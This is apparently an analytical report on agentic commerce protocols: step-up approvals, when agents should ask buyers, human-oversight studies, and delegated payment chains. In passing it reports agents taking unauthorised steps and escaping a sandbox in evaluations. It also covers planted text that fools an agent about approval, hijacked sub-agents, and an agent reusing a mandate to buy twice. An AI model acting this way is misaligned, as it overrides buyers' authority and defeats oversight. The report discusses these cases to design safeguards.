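AP2 only recommends tools for managing live mandates, so a developer with a reason to leave them out can still follow the protocol. It doesn't cover how mandates are managed in a separate wallet or a bank's app. A buyer who signed through one of these may have to ask the agent she no longer trusts what it can still buy.

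## When the agent must stop and ask

Signed limits let an agent finish many purchases while the buyer is away. When it can't finish one, a step-up brings her back to approve the order, prove who she is or supply something missing. The way to stop a purchase is mostly the same across protocols, but what her approval then covers and how long the purchase can wait for it are much less settled.

### The triggers in AP2

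Suppose the sleeping buyer's mandate contains the 30-day returns constraint that her agent's maker invented. The shop doesn't recognise it, so it refuses the order and returns a signed receipt with the error "unresolved_constraint". A shop or wallet provider uses the same error when it recognises a constraint but can't tell whether the order meets it. AP2 lets the agent respond to this error by asking the buyer. The agent drafts closed mandates for the exact order, the trusted surface shows them to her, and if she signs, the purchase continues as though she had been present.

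AP2 defines three other errors. One means that the shop doesn't support mandates, in which case the agent may send her to an ordinary checkout. The other two are terminal and mean either that the credential failed verification or that the mandate doesn't permit the purchase.

Under this division, if shipping brings the order to $201, the natural reply is the terminal error, because the wallet provider can evaluate the $200 ceiling and the order exceeds it. Yet a person could approve or reject a one-dollar overrun in seconds. The agent can still draft a new mandate for $201 and ask the user to sign it, but the error doesn't indicate that option.

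A merchant can also require the buyer to confirm a purchase when it is unsure what the buyer wants, and the merchant, wallet provider or issuing bank can demand a 3-D Secure check. A buyer who passes that check may not have seen that the sale is final.

The refusal receipt contains an error code, a hash of the refused mandate and, optionally, a plain-language description. It has no separate field for the constraint that failed, so if the shop omits the description, the buyer may learn only that something was unresolved.

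The receipt also lets the agent use the open mandate again, because AP2 forbids double use only until a rejection arrives. The agent could ask her about one shop's shoes and, while she sleeps, buy a pair from another shop on her list. If she then approves the first order, she gets two pairs. The agent company's code should block use of the open mandate while a question is pending.

### Waiting states in the other protocols

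In UCP, the shop reports the status of each checkout. UCP's *Checkout Capability* defines a status called "requires_escalation", in which the buyer has to take over. The shop must supply a link to its own checkout page, preferably with the buyer's cart intact. Shopify's developer documentation shows the same status field and link in the August 2026 version of UCP.

In one of UCP's examples, a checkout has three problems. The phone number is badly formatted, which the agent can fix. The buyer has to choose a delivery window in person, because the shop can't collect that choice through the protocol. The shop also requires additional verification for orders over $500. The agent fixes the phone number first, then hands the checkout to the buyer. A shop can use the same mechanism for a customer's first purchase, and could also use it for final-sale goods.

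UCP also requires the agent's platform to display warnings such as allergen notices to the buyer next to the product, or to send her to the shop's page if it can't. Taken literally, this rule would halt an unattended grocery order that included a jar of nut butter, since nobody is there to see the warning. That seems right for allergens but excessive for the energy label on a light bulb, which a shop can mark in the same way.

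Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* (ACP) relies more on the payment token. It describes a checkout session that the agent creates, updates and completes. OpenAI's token is capped at the checkout total, so a higher price would require a new allowance, and the buyer would have to approve the purchase in ChatGPT again.

A2A, the messaging protocol, has two states that can pause any task. In its specification's example, a person writes "Book me a flight", the agent asks for the departure city and destination, and the task stays in the "input required" state until she answers. The "auth required" state is for a step that exceeds the agent's authority. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for developers, describes this state as a need for authentication, but A2A's own text is about authorisation. A developer who relied on Google Cloud's description might accept a login as permission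 to buy.

If one agent is working for another, each can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on agent infrastructure, notes that A2A deliberately doesn't define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can revoke it. Agents must not assume that the approval extends to later messages in the same task. If she approves the shoes and the agent then adds socks, nothing in A2A lets the agent treat the socks as approved. An AP2 closed mandate would fill this gap for purchases, because it names one order and one amount.

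In MCP, a server, such as a shop's, can ask the user a question through the app she is using, which MCP calls *elicitation*. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the app can show a simple form or, with her consent, open a web page. Servers must use a web page for payment credentials, which keeps card numbers away from the model. She can accept, decline or cancel. "Cancel" covers closing the window and a page that failed to load, so a technical fault doesn't count as accepting or declining.

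An "accept" is weak evidence that the user agreed to pay. The app sends it without her signature, and the specification only recommends that apps have approval controls. It also recommends that apps fill in any default values the server supplies, so a shop could send an approval box already set to "yes". If the request is to open a web page, "accept" means only that she agreed to open it. A form is a reasonable way to collect details such as a shoe size, but payment approval should happen on a trusted surface.

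The July 2026 version of MCP also changed how a request waits for an answer. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call with the result "input_required", and the app repeats the call once it has an answer. The server can store the information it needs to continue in a protected string that the app sends back. The specification recommends that this string expire quickly and work only for the same user and request. Someone could still replay it before it expires, so a shop must separately make sure that one answer doesn't result in two purchases.

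| Protocol | How the purchase waits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The verifier has refused, and the agent needs a new signature | No payment; AP2 sets no deadline for the question |
| UCP | The checkout is in "requires_escalation" | The shop's checkout expires, by default six hours after it was opened |
| ACP | The checkout has no usable payment token | The shop can't collect the money |
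| A2A | The task is paused | The task stays paused until someone resumes or ends it |
| MCP | The call has ended, and the app may repeat it | Nothing happens, and the saved state should expire |

By default, a UCP checkout opened at three in the morning lasts until nine, which would let many buyers answer after waking. An open checkout doesn't guarantee the shoe will still be in stock.

### What Muse and Dots ask about

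Meta's Muse browses without asking but stops to ask before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. PPC Land reports that its designers chose this because people who get a prompt at every step learn to approve everything. The request appears as a card with accept and reject buttons, which is a fixed part of the interface rather than a conversation with the model. A person who rejects all three of Muse's payment routes can finish on the merchant's website.

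Muse users have more control over access than over the purchase prompt. They can let Muse read their email but not send any, and can inspect its activity log and the permissions they have given. Withholding permission to send is safer than relying on a prompt because the user can't approve a bad message by mistake.

OpenAI's wallet for Dots requires a security check for every purchase. This rule is easy to understand and leaves the agent no discretion, but a frequent buyer would see many checks for small purchases, which is the problem Muse's designers were trying to avoid. As described, both products ask about every purchase, whether or not the buyer could return the goods.

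### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule shows why returns should matter. The agent should ask when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the purchase is bad, L is the loss the buyer couldn't recover, c is the chance that she would catch the problem if asked, and k is the cost of interrupting her. The left side is what a question saves on average. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

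| | Refundable $200 shoes | Final-sale $200 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad purchase (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Unrecoverable loss (L) | $10 for return postage | $200 |
| Chance she catches it (c) | 60% | 60% |
| Average saving from asking | $0.30 | $6.00 |
| Cost of interrupting her (k) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

The price is the same in both columns, so a trigger based on price alone would treat both purchases the same way. With these figures, asking is worthwhile once the unrecoverable loss exceeds about $33.

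The risk of delay can change whether the agent should ask. Suppose the final-sale shoe is worth $40 more to the buyer than its price, and there is a 50% chance that it will sell out before she replies. Asking then also risks losing a good purchase, which costs 0.95 × 0.5 × $40 = $19 on average. This raises the total cost of the interruption to $20, which is more than the $6 saving, so the agent should buy without asking.

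The rule is least reliable when the buyer isn't paying attention. If she would catch only one bad purchase in ten, the saving on the final-sale shoes falls to $1, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The agent still shouldn't necessarily buy them, because the rule only compares asking with buying and leaves out the option of not buying. Refusing may be better than either when the possible loss is large and the buyer can't judge the purchase from what she sees on the screen. The next section covers evidence on how often people catch problems.

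### Who should enforce the question

The agent has the best information for estimating p because it has the buyer's original request, the conversation and the alternatives it rejected. But if the agent alone decides when to ask, it may not ask when it should. Planted text might convince it that the buyer has already approved, or it may misread a shoe size and still be confident. Agents given a legitimate task can also take steps that nobody authorised. AGNTCY notes this pattern in Anthropic's controlled evaluations and in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation where agents escaped their sandbox.

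The agent should therefore be free to ask extra questions but unable to skip the required ones. Several other parties could enforce those.

A separate program can check what the agent tries to do. Muse has one called Sentinel, which runs on the same machine but separately from the agent. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. AGNTCY's access controls let an administrator mark a tool "Needs Approval". When an agent calls that tool, the system halts the call, notifies a registered device and waits briefly for a person to respond.

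Such a program has to recognise a purchase before it can stop one. AGNTCY observes that an MCP call names the tool, while an A2A message may contain only a sentence such as "Restart payments-api in production." A fixed rule can't reliably interpret sentences, and a second language model could also make mistakes. UCP's "Complete Checkout" operation is much easier to catch because it has a fixed name. An agent that clicks buttons in a browser is harder to check because shops label their buttons differently. The program usually belongs to the company that runs the agent, and that company may be reluctant to interrupt sales.

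The shop knows whether it will take the shoes back, but it profits from the sale. Platforms can overrule shops. PPC Land reports that Shopify's policy requires agents that buy for people to include human review. If Shopify applied this rule strictly, it would protect buyers of final-sale goods but also prevent the overnight purchase.

For most payments, the wallet provider is best placed to enforce the rule above because it can withhold the payment token, but it can't see the returns policy. AP2's payment record has no field showing whether a purchase is refundable. Adding a signed yes-or-no field would let the provider apply something close to the rule without revealing what the buyer bought.

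Outside enforcement can cost more than it saves. With the same invented figures, 50 of every 1,000 purchases are bad. A wallet provider that asks about all 1,000 sends 950 needless questions and catches 30 of the bad purchases. The interruptions cost $1,000 in total, while the caught purchases save $6,000 if the shoes are final sale but only $300 if they are refundable.

A fraud model can help the agent choose which purchases to ask about. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 purchases, including 40 of the bad ones. Asking about a flagged purchase then saves $2.40 on average even if the shoes are refundable, so it is worth the interruption. Only ten of the 900 unflagged purchases are bad, but asking about one still saves $1.33 on average if the shoes are final sale, slightly more than asking costs.

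Delay also loses sales, though perhaps fewer than agent companies fear. Walmart's shoppers bought more readily on its own site than inside ChatGPT, so sending buyers to the shop's page doesn't necessarily drive them away. But those shoppers were available to respond, while an agent's user may be asleep. If the agent must ask before buying concert tickets or limited releases, they will often sell out before the user answers.

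On balance, wallet providers should require the buyer's approval for large purchases that she can't reverse, and let small refundable ones through within the limits she has signed. Some buyers will miss an item they wanted because the agent had to wait for approval. They should be able to choose beforehand, on a screen the agent doesn't control, whether to accept that risk or waive the approval requirement.

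### If nobody answers

In all five protocols, the purchase normally doesn't happen if the buyer doesn't answer. Under India's e-mandates, by contrast, the payment goes ahead unless the customer objects in time. But she has already authenticated the arrangement, and her bank sends the notice.

If the overnight shoe is final sale and the buyer can't get it later, approval by default costs her less on average than refusal when the chance of a bad purchase is below about 17%. If the chance is still 5%, refusing costs her $38 on average (0.95 × $40) and buying costs her $10 (0.05 × $200). But a step-up often happens because a check has failed, which makes a bad purchase more likely. At 20%, refusing costs $32 and buying costs $40.

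These averages also leave out attackers. If silence counts as approval, an attacker can get a request approved without deceiving the buyer, by sending it while she is asleep or her phone battery is dead. It is therefore safer for the agent to treat silence as refusal when a transaction is outside her signed limits or can't be reversed. For refundable purchases within her limits, a notice with time to object is usually enough.

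The buyer could also decide in advance what happens if she doesn't answer. When she signs the mandate, the trusted surface could offer the option "If I don't answer within 20 minutes, buy it anyway", with a separate spending limit for final-sale goods. Her advance instruction, rather than her silence, would then authorise the purchase. AP2 has no standard constraint for this, so wallet providers would first have to adopt one.

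A short reservation would solve more of the problem, because the shop could hold the shoe until the buyer wakes in the morning and decides. But shops that expect to sell out within minutes have little reason to offer a reservation unless she pays a deposit.

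## How well people check what they approve

A step-up protects the buyer only if she reads the request, can tell a good purchase from a bad one, and refuses the bad one. She may tap "approve" without reading because the last thirty requests were fine. She may read every line and still miss that the product code is for the wrong shoe size, a men's 9. Or she may notice something odd and approve anyway, because the cart is full and she assumes the agent chose correctly.

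*Habituation* means responding less to a signal as it repeats. People who build agents call this *approval fatigue* when the signal is a request for permission. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it independently. These problems need different remedies. Sending fewer requests may help a buyer who has stopped reading them, but it won't help one whose screen doesn't show the size.

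Browser makers faced this problem more than a decade ago. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to over 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about untrustworthy connections but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and how they respond probably depends largely on its design and frequency.

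### What users of coding agents do

Programmers were the first people to supervise agents in large numbers, so most field data is about them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 agent actions taken through its public interface for developers. New users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

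Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programming, but the reasons users interrupt make it weaker evidence of safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also have less time to step in when an agent is shopping, because it completes a payment in one step, whereas a programmer can interrupt a forty-minute task halfway through.

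Anthropic also found that 73% of the actions in its developer sample appeared to have some human involvement, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these estimates, and e-commerce accounted for at most a few percent of the actions. A final-sale purchase would be one of the rare irreversible actions, and we can learn little about those from averages across the whole sample.

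Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company had an interest in showing that people check badly, because it was promoting a feature that replaces most of those requests with an automated check. The approval rate also doesn't by itself show how well users check, since a careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users don't find the requests worth answering.

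*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked AI-written code for open-source projects, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

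Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, mainly because the number of comments fell. That inference is weak, since better code also needs fewer comments, and they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. The study shows that scrutiny declined, but some of the decline may have been a reasonable response to better code.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request was uninformative, such as a short, routine-looking command that ran a script without showing what the script would do to the files.

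### Planted dangers and unrequested purchases

To test whether approvals stop bad actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, gave them a programming task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command couldn't run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

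The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they weren't risking their own work. People protecting their own files or money might do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

In the worked example for the rule on when an agent should ask, the buyer had a 60% chance of catching a bad purchase. If her chance is only 13.6%, asking about the final-sale shoes saves $1.36 on average, barely more than the $1 cost of interrupting her. If it is 5%, asking saves 50 cents on average and isn't worth doing.

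Yan (2026) reports a more encouraging figure in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a language model passed on, which included all seven that went beyond the request. The third wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

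People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The group with a model screening for them blocked 53.9%, and the group with its own rules only about 40%. Two of the unrequested actions were small purchases, and the approvals for those look like this:

| Unrequested purchase | Decided on every action | Model screened first | Own rule set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
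| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already settled the matter, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Yan also added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, and nobody was spending real money. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that advance rules make people more careful. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel that they have already done the checking. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

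"Never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules and "ask" for 114. An open mandate with a $200 ceiling works like a "never" rule above $200, which is a good reason to prefer it to a promise that the agent will check first.

Yan's participants caught much more than Anthropic's testers because Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount and recipient. More than a third of the actions were also unrequested, which gave participants frequent reminders to pay attention, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A real shopper would probably see requests as readable as Yan's, with problems as rare as in Anthropic's test.

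A readable request isn't enough for people to catch a hidden fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem or misread the evidence when they had it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found developers treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

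The shoe buyer would see a declined card, but the men's 9 under a correct photograph is a hidden failure. A generic check, such as a glance at the price and the picture, would miss it.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, investigated and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024.

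On a bank holiday, a spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was down, so the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, each worth $7,684.40, instead of the field for dollars. The trader then checked one field that should have shown the total value. Because a data feed had also failed, the system multiplied the 58 million units by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

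At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible at a time. The PRA counted 65 of them as "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were "soft" warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling through the list. The soft warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom, and it showed no figure because the system couldn't calculate one after the data feed failed.

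The hard blocks cancelled part of the order. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that displayed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancel part of it | −$248bn |
| The trading system doesn't accept some orders | −$7bn |
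| The system starts selling the rest in small portions | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspend more orders during trading | −$163bn |
| Shares sold before the trader cancels | $1.4bn |

The human monitors didn't stop the order either. One desk, which was covering for colleagues on leave, didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have received, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled. The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 while using a separate risk system to check a colleague's entry, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

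The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses in trading controls going back to 2018.

The trader skipped most of the warnings, but even a careful check of the value field would not have revealed the error, because the field displayed a false number that happened to look right. Approving the confirmation box is harder to excuse because it displayed the true total. The trader had just dismissed 711 warnings and probably treated the box as a formality. A hard limit on the whole basket, which Citigroup's New York desk already had, would have blocked the order regardless of what the trader clicked.

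The same problems could arise in agent payments. If a checkout lists every allergen notice, shipping option and loyalty offer before the total, the buyer may skip to the button. If the agent misreads her request and also writes the summary she uses to check the purchase, she may see the number she expects and miss the mistake.

### What consumers say they want

Surveys suggest that most people don't yet want agents to buy things on their own, though Mastercard's figure of one in ten is far below the 37% that PYMNTS reported. The gap may come from the wording, since Mastercard's figure is for autonomous purchases and PYMNTS's is for letting an agent authorise payments, which could include payments the person has just confirmed. Mastercard also has interests on both sides, because it earns money when agents pay by card and promotes Verifiable Intent as a solution to the distrust its survey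 found.

Surveys of this kind record what people expect to want. Yan's participants, by contrast, had to choose a setting and then use it for a simulated day. For spending, 31 of 35 chose "ask", which is consistent with the caution people expressed in the surveys. Yet 19 of those 31 then approved a lounge pass they had never requested. Companies should take seriously that people want a say before their money is spent, but the popularity of approval prompts isn't evidence that the prompts protect anyone.

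### Designs with some evidence behind them

Sending fewer requests has the most obvious appeal. A common method in programming is a *sandbox*, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. That figure doesn't measure whether people judged the remaining requests better. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that they would, but Yan's rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 and blocked less.

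The saving also depends on dropping the right requests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An agent company that advertises few interruptions should therefore have to show how many bad purchases its agent makes without asking.

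Another way to reduce requests is to ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do, and the user edits or approves it before work begins. According to Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of such plans and 3% of single requests. Many rejections are probably requests to do the task differently, unrelated to danger, but they show that people are reading the plans and making decisions. For shopping, the equivalent is to settle the product, seller, budget and return terms together before the agent starts.

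What the approval screen shows matters as much as how often it appears. Some agents ask only "Allow this action?" For a purchase, the most useful thing to show is probably any difference between the request and the order, such as "You asked for a women's 9. This is a men's 9." This would make a hidden defect visible, and visible defects are the kind that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught. Fixed code on the trusted surface would have to make the comparison.

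No study here tested such a screen on purchases, but two are related. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) ran three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. It found that people missed small but important errors in a long log of the agent's steps, and that a redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied software practitioners, who described clicking through familiar prompts, and it suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Adding "You can't return this" to the screen would take almost no work, provided the shop publishes its terms in a form software can read.

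One case supports delaying large transactions. Citigroup's system was selling the shares gradually over the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled the order. The delay helped only because the trader happened to look at an independent record in the meantime. A buyer who waits an hour and then looks at the same misleading summary gains nothing. A notice from her bank that states the true amount and gives her an hour to cancel would be much better, but the delay would not suit goods that sell out in minutes, such as some shoes.

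A second approver often adds less protection than it seems to. Citigroup had two teams watching, and neither warned the trader. In Anthropic's planted-command test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human refusals would have added only 6 to that total, while the automated check would have added 800 to the number that humans refused. Software may therefore be the better second approver for routine requests. But in a separate test with synthetic attacks, the same check still missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A human second approver is most useful when she has information that the buyer and the software lack, such as whether the office already has forty chairs.

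Reviewing a sample of purchases afterwards suits firms with many small orders. If 20 of 1,000 purchases are bad, a random sample of 50 has nearly a two-in-three chance of including at least one. Yu and colleagues propose checking long runs of approvals by the same reviewer, though they haven't tested the idea. A firm could also plant an occasional false request, as Anthropic's vendor did, to measure how closely its staff are reading. Sampling happens too late to stop an irreversible payment, but it can reveal a faulty agent before it makes more purchases.

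### Whether an unused veto is worth having

People can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep approval steps. An agent company may propose better purchases if it knows that customers can refuse them, even if no one ever does. An approval also establishes who made the decision.

A customer's veto deters bad proposals only if they fail often enough to hurt whoever makes them. An attacker who sent 1,000 dangerous requests to people like Anthropic's testers would get about 864 through and lose little from the rest. A company that wants to sell extras is deterred even less. In Yan's most protective condition, 12 of 34 people still accepted travel insurance they hadn't asked for. That rate would be very good for a seller, so the veto gives it a reason to ask more often. Refusals would deter more if they had consequences beyond the single sale, for example if wallet providers counted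 them and restricted agents whose proposals customers often reject.

The argument about responsibility is stronger inside a firm, where managers can train the person who approves and redesign her screen. Even there, the person who approves may not bear all the responsibility. The regulators fined Citigroup although the trader had clicked "OK", and the FCA called the warning window "poorly designed". Citigroup could fix the window, so holding it responsible gave it a reason to do so.

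A consumer's approval can remove some of the agent company's incentive to make the approval screen clearer. The company designs the screen and is best placed to improve it, but the record of the buyer's tap protects the company if she complains. Her approval should therefore count against her only for facts that the screen displayed clearly. If it showed $199 and hid "final sale" behind a link, she has agreed to the price, and the company should be responsible for the rest.

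## Agents that hire, negotiate with and pay other agents

Suppose a traveller gives her agent $500 to arrange a weekend in another city. The agent hires one specialist agent to buy train tickets, another to book a hotel and a third to find a walking tour. The hotel's own agent quotes prices. She approved the $500 and will see the bookings afterwards, but no person on either side takes part in the steps between.

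The AP2 specification describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as conceptually possible, but leaves it out of scope. The main obstacle is that an open mandate names one agent's public key, so a hired agent with a different key can't complete a purchase under it. The first agent could share its private key, but then nobody could tell which agent had signed what. For now, it is safer for the specialists to search and negotiate while the original agent signs every purchase. This is manageable for three bookings, but much less so if the specialists have to buy within seconds or hire specialists of their own.

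### Passing on less authority than one received

A *delegation chain* is the sequence of authorisations by which a principal empowers an agent, which may empower another. For the chain to be safe, no agent may pass on more authority than it received, each agent must sign what it passes on, and the last verifier must be able to trace the authority back to a person. For the hotel, that could work as follows:

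1. The traveller signs a mandate for up to $500 of travel, which names her agent's key.
2. Her agent signs a second mandate for up to $300, for hotels only, which names the hotel specialist's key and expires that night.
3. The specialist signs a booking for $290.
4. The traveller's wallet provider receives the booking and both mandates. It checks that the traveller signed the first mandate, that each later signature matches the key named one step earlier, and that the booking satisfies both sets of limits.

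The wallet provider has to test the booking against every mandate in the chain. If it tested only the last one, an agent that wrote $800 into the second mandate, by mistake or because of planted text, would have passed on more spending authority than it had. When the provider tests the booking against both mandates, the traveller's $500 limit holds whatever agents further down the chain write.

The traveller's limits can survive this process even when her meaning is lost. If she asks for "somewhere quiet", her agent might ask the specialist for "central, four stars", and the specialist might book a room above a nightclub. She had a chance to correct her agent's translation of her request into limits, but she never saw the version it sent to the specialist. The specialist also sends text back to her agent, so a hijacked specialist can send it malicious instructions.

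### Four designs for the chain

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act in another service without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extends it to chains of agents. An agent gives its token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token for the hired agent. The new token can name the person, the agent now acting and, in nested form, any agents that acted earlier. Those earlier agents are listed for information only, and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The server's policy determines how much the new token permits, so the token's structure doesn't guarantee that the hired agent has less authority than the agent that hired it.

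*Macaroons* guarantee it mathematically. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed these tokens so that any holder can add a restriction but nobody can remove one. They rely on HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Suppose the wallet provider has a secret key K and issues a token with this signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

To add the restriction c₁, "at most $300", the traveller's agent computes

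s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and gives the specialist c₁ and s₁ but not s₀. The specialist can add "tonight only" in the same way, using s₁ as the key. It can't remove the $300 limit, because it would need s₀ and can't run the hash backwards to find it. The wallet provider knows K, so it can recompute the whole sequence and compare the result.

Macaroons are fast, and an agent can pass one on without calling a server. But only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, so the hotel would have to ask the wallet provider. Macaroons also don't record who added each restriction, and a thief can use a stolen one unless a restriction ties it to a particular key.

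In a third design, each agent signs a mandate for the next with an ordinary digital signature, which anyone with the public keys can check. Baur (2026) proposes this in an individual draft, *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)*. According to Baur Software, the chain starts with a key on the person's device, and every later mandate must be at least as restrictive as its parent. The hotel's agent would have its own chain, so a booking would connect two chains, each leading back to a principal. The draft requires no central registry, so anyone can easily adopt the protocol without permission, but no party is certain to see every payment.

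In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a design closer to existing login systems. They add a credential that identifies the agent and a delegation token that links the agent to a user and the permissions that user granted. They also suggest translating plain-language permissions into access rules that people can inspect. Companies could build this on systems they already run, which is a large practical advantage.

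| Design | What keeps authority from growing | Who can check it | Weak point between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The server's policy | Services that trust the server | Both firms must trust a common server |
| Macaroons | The chained hash | Holders of the root key | A shop can't check one by itself |
| Chained mandates | The verifier's test of every mandate | Anyone with the public keys | No shared count of spending |
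| Authenticated delegation | The limits in the delegation token | Services that trust the issuers | Services must accept a new credential |

A travel purchase could reasonably use macaroons for the payment, because the wallet provider both issues and checks permission to spend. The hotel has to check what the specialist may book, so signed mandates would suit the booking. AP2 already separates the payment from the goods in a purchase.

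### A $500 budget and three agents

The traveller's agent gives each of three specialists a cap of $300. Each specialist's mandate passes every check because it is narrower than the one above it, which has a cap of $500. But together the specialists can spend $900.

More levels of hiring make this worse. If each of the three specialists hires three helpers and passes on its $300 cap, the nine helpers can spend $2,700 without any of them exceeding a mandate. To keep total spending within the amount the person approved, either the caps of the agents at the bottom of the chain must add up to no more than that amount, or somebody must check before each payment that it won't push the total over the limit.

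Suppose the specialists find a train for $180, a hotel for $290 and a tour for $120, and try to buy them in that order:

| Method | Train, $180 | Hotel, $290 | Tour, $120 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 cap each, no common count | Paid | Paid | Paid | $590 |
| Budget divided into $200, $200 and $100 | Paid | Refused | Refused | $180 |
| $300 cap each, counted against $500 | Paid | Paid | Refused | $470 |

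Dividing the budget is simple and works even if the specialists use three different wallets. But the train specialist has $20 it doesn't need, while the tour specialist is $20 short. The original agent could move money between them, but it would first have to cancel the old mandates. Otherwise, the transfer could create the same overspending problem.

Counting in one place makes better use of the money but requires every payment to pass through one party, usually the wallet provider. That party would have to check the total and reserve the money in one step, as it would for a single agent's budget. Keeping the $300 caps as well would stop one faulty specialist from spending everything.

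Neither method guarantees a sensible trip. In the middle row, the traveller gets a train ticket but no hotel room. Her agent could avoid this by collecting all three quotes before anyone buys. Since they total $590, it would then look for a cheaper hotel or drop the tour. However, a quote can expire while the agent waits for the others.

### Payments too small to approve

The specialists may also buy things the traveller never sees, such as a weather forecast or a list of hotel prices. Coinbase's x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) from Stripe and Tempo handle such purchases in much the same way:

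1. The agent asks a server for data.
2. The server answers "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the currency and where to send the money.
3. The agent's software signs a payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment and returns the data.

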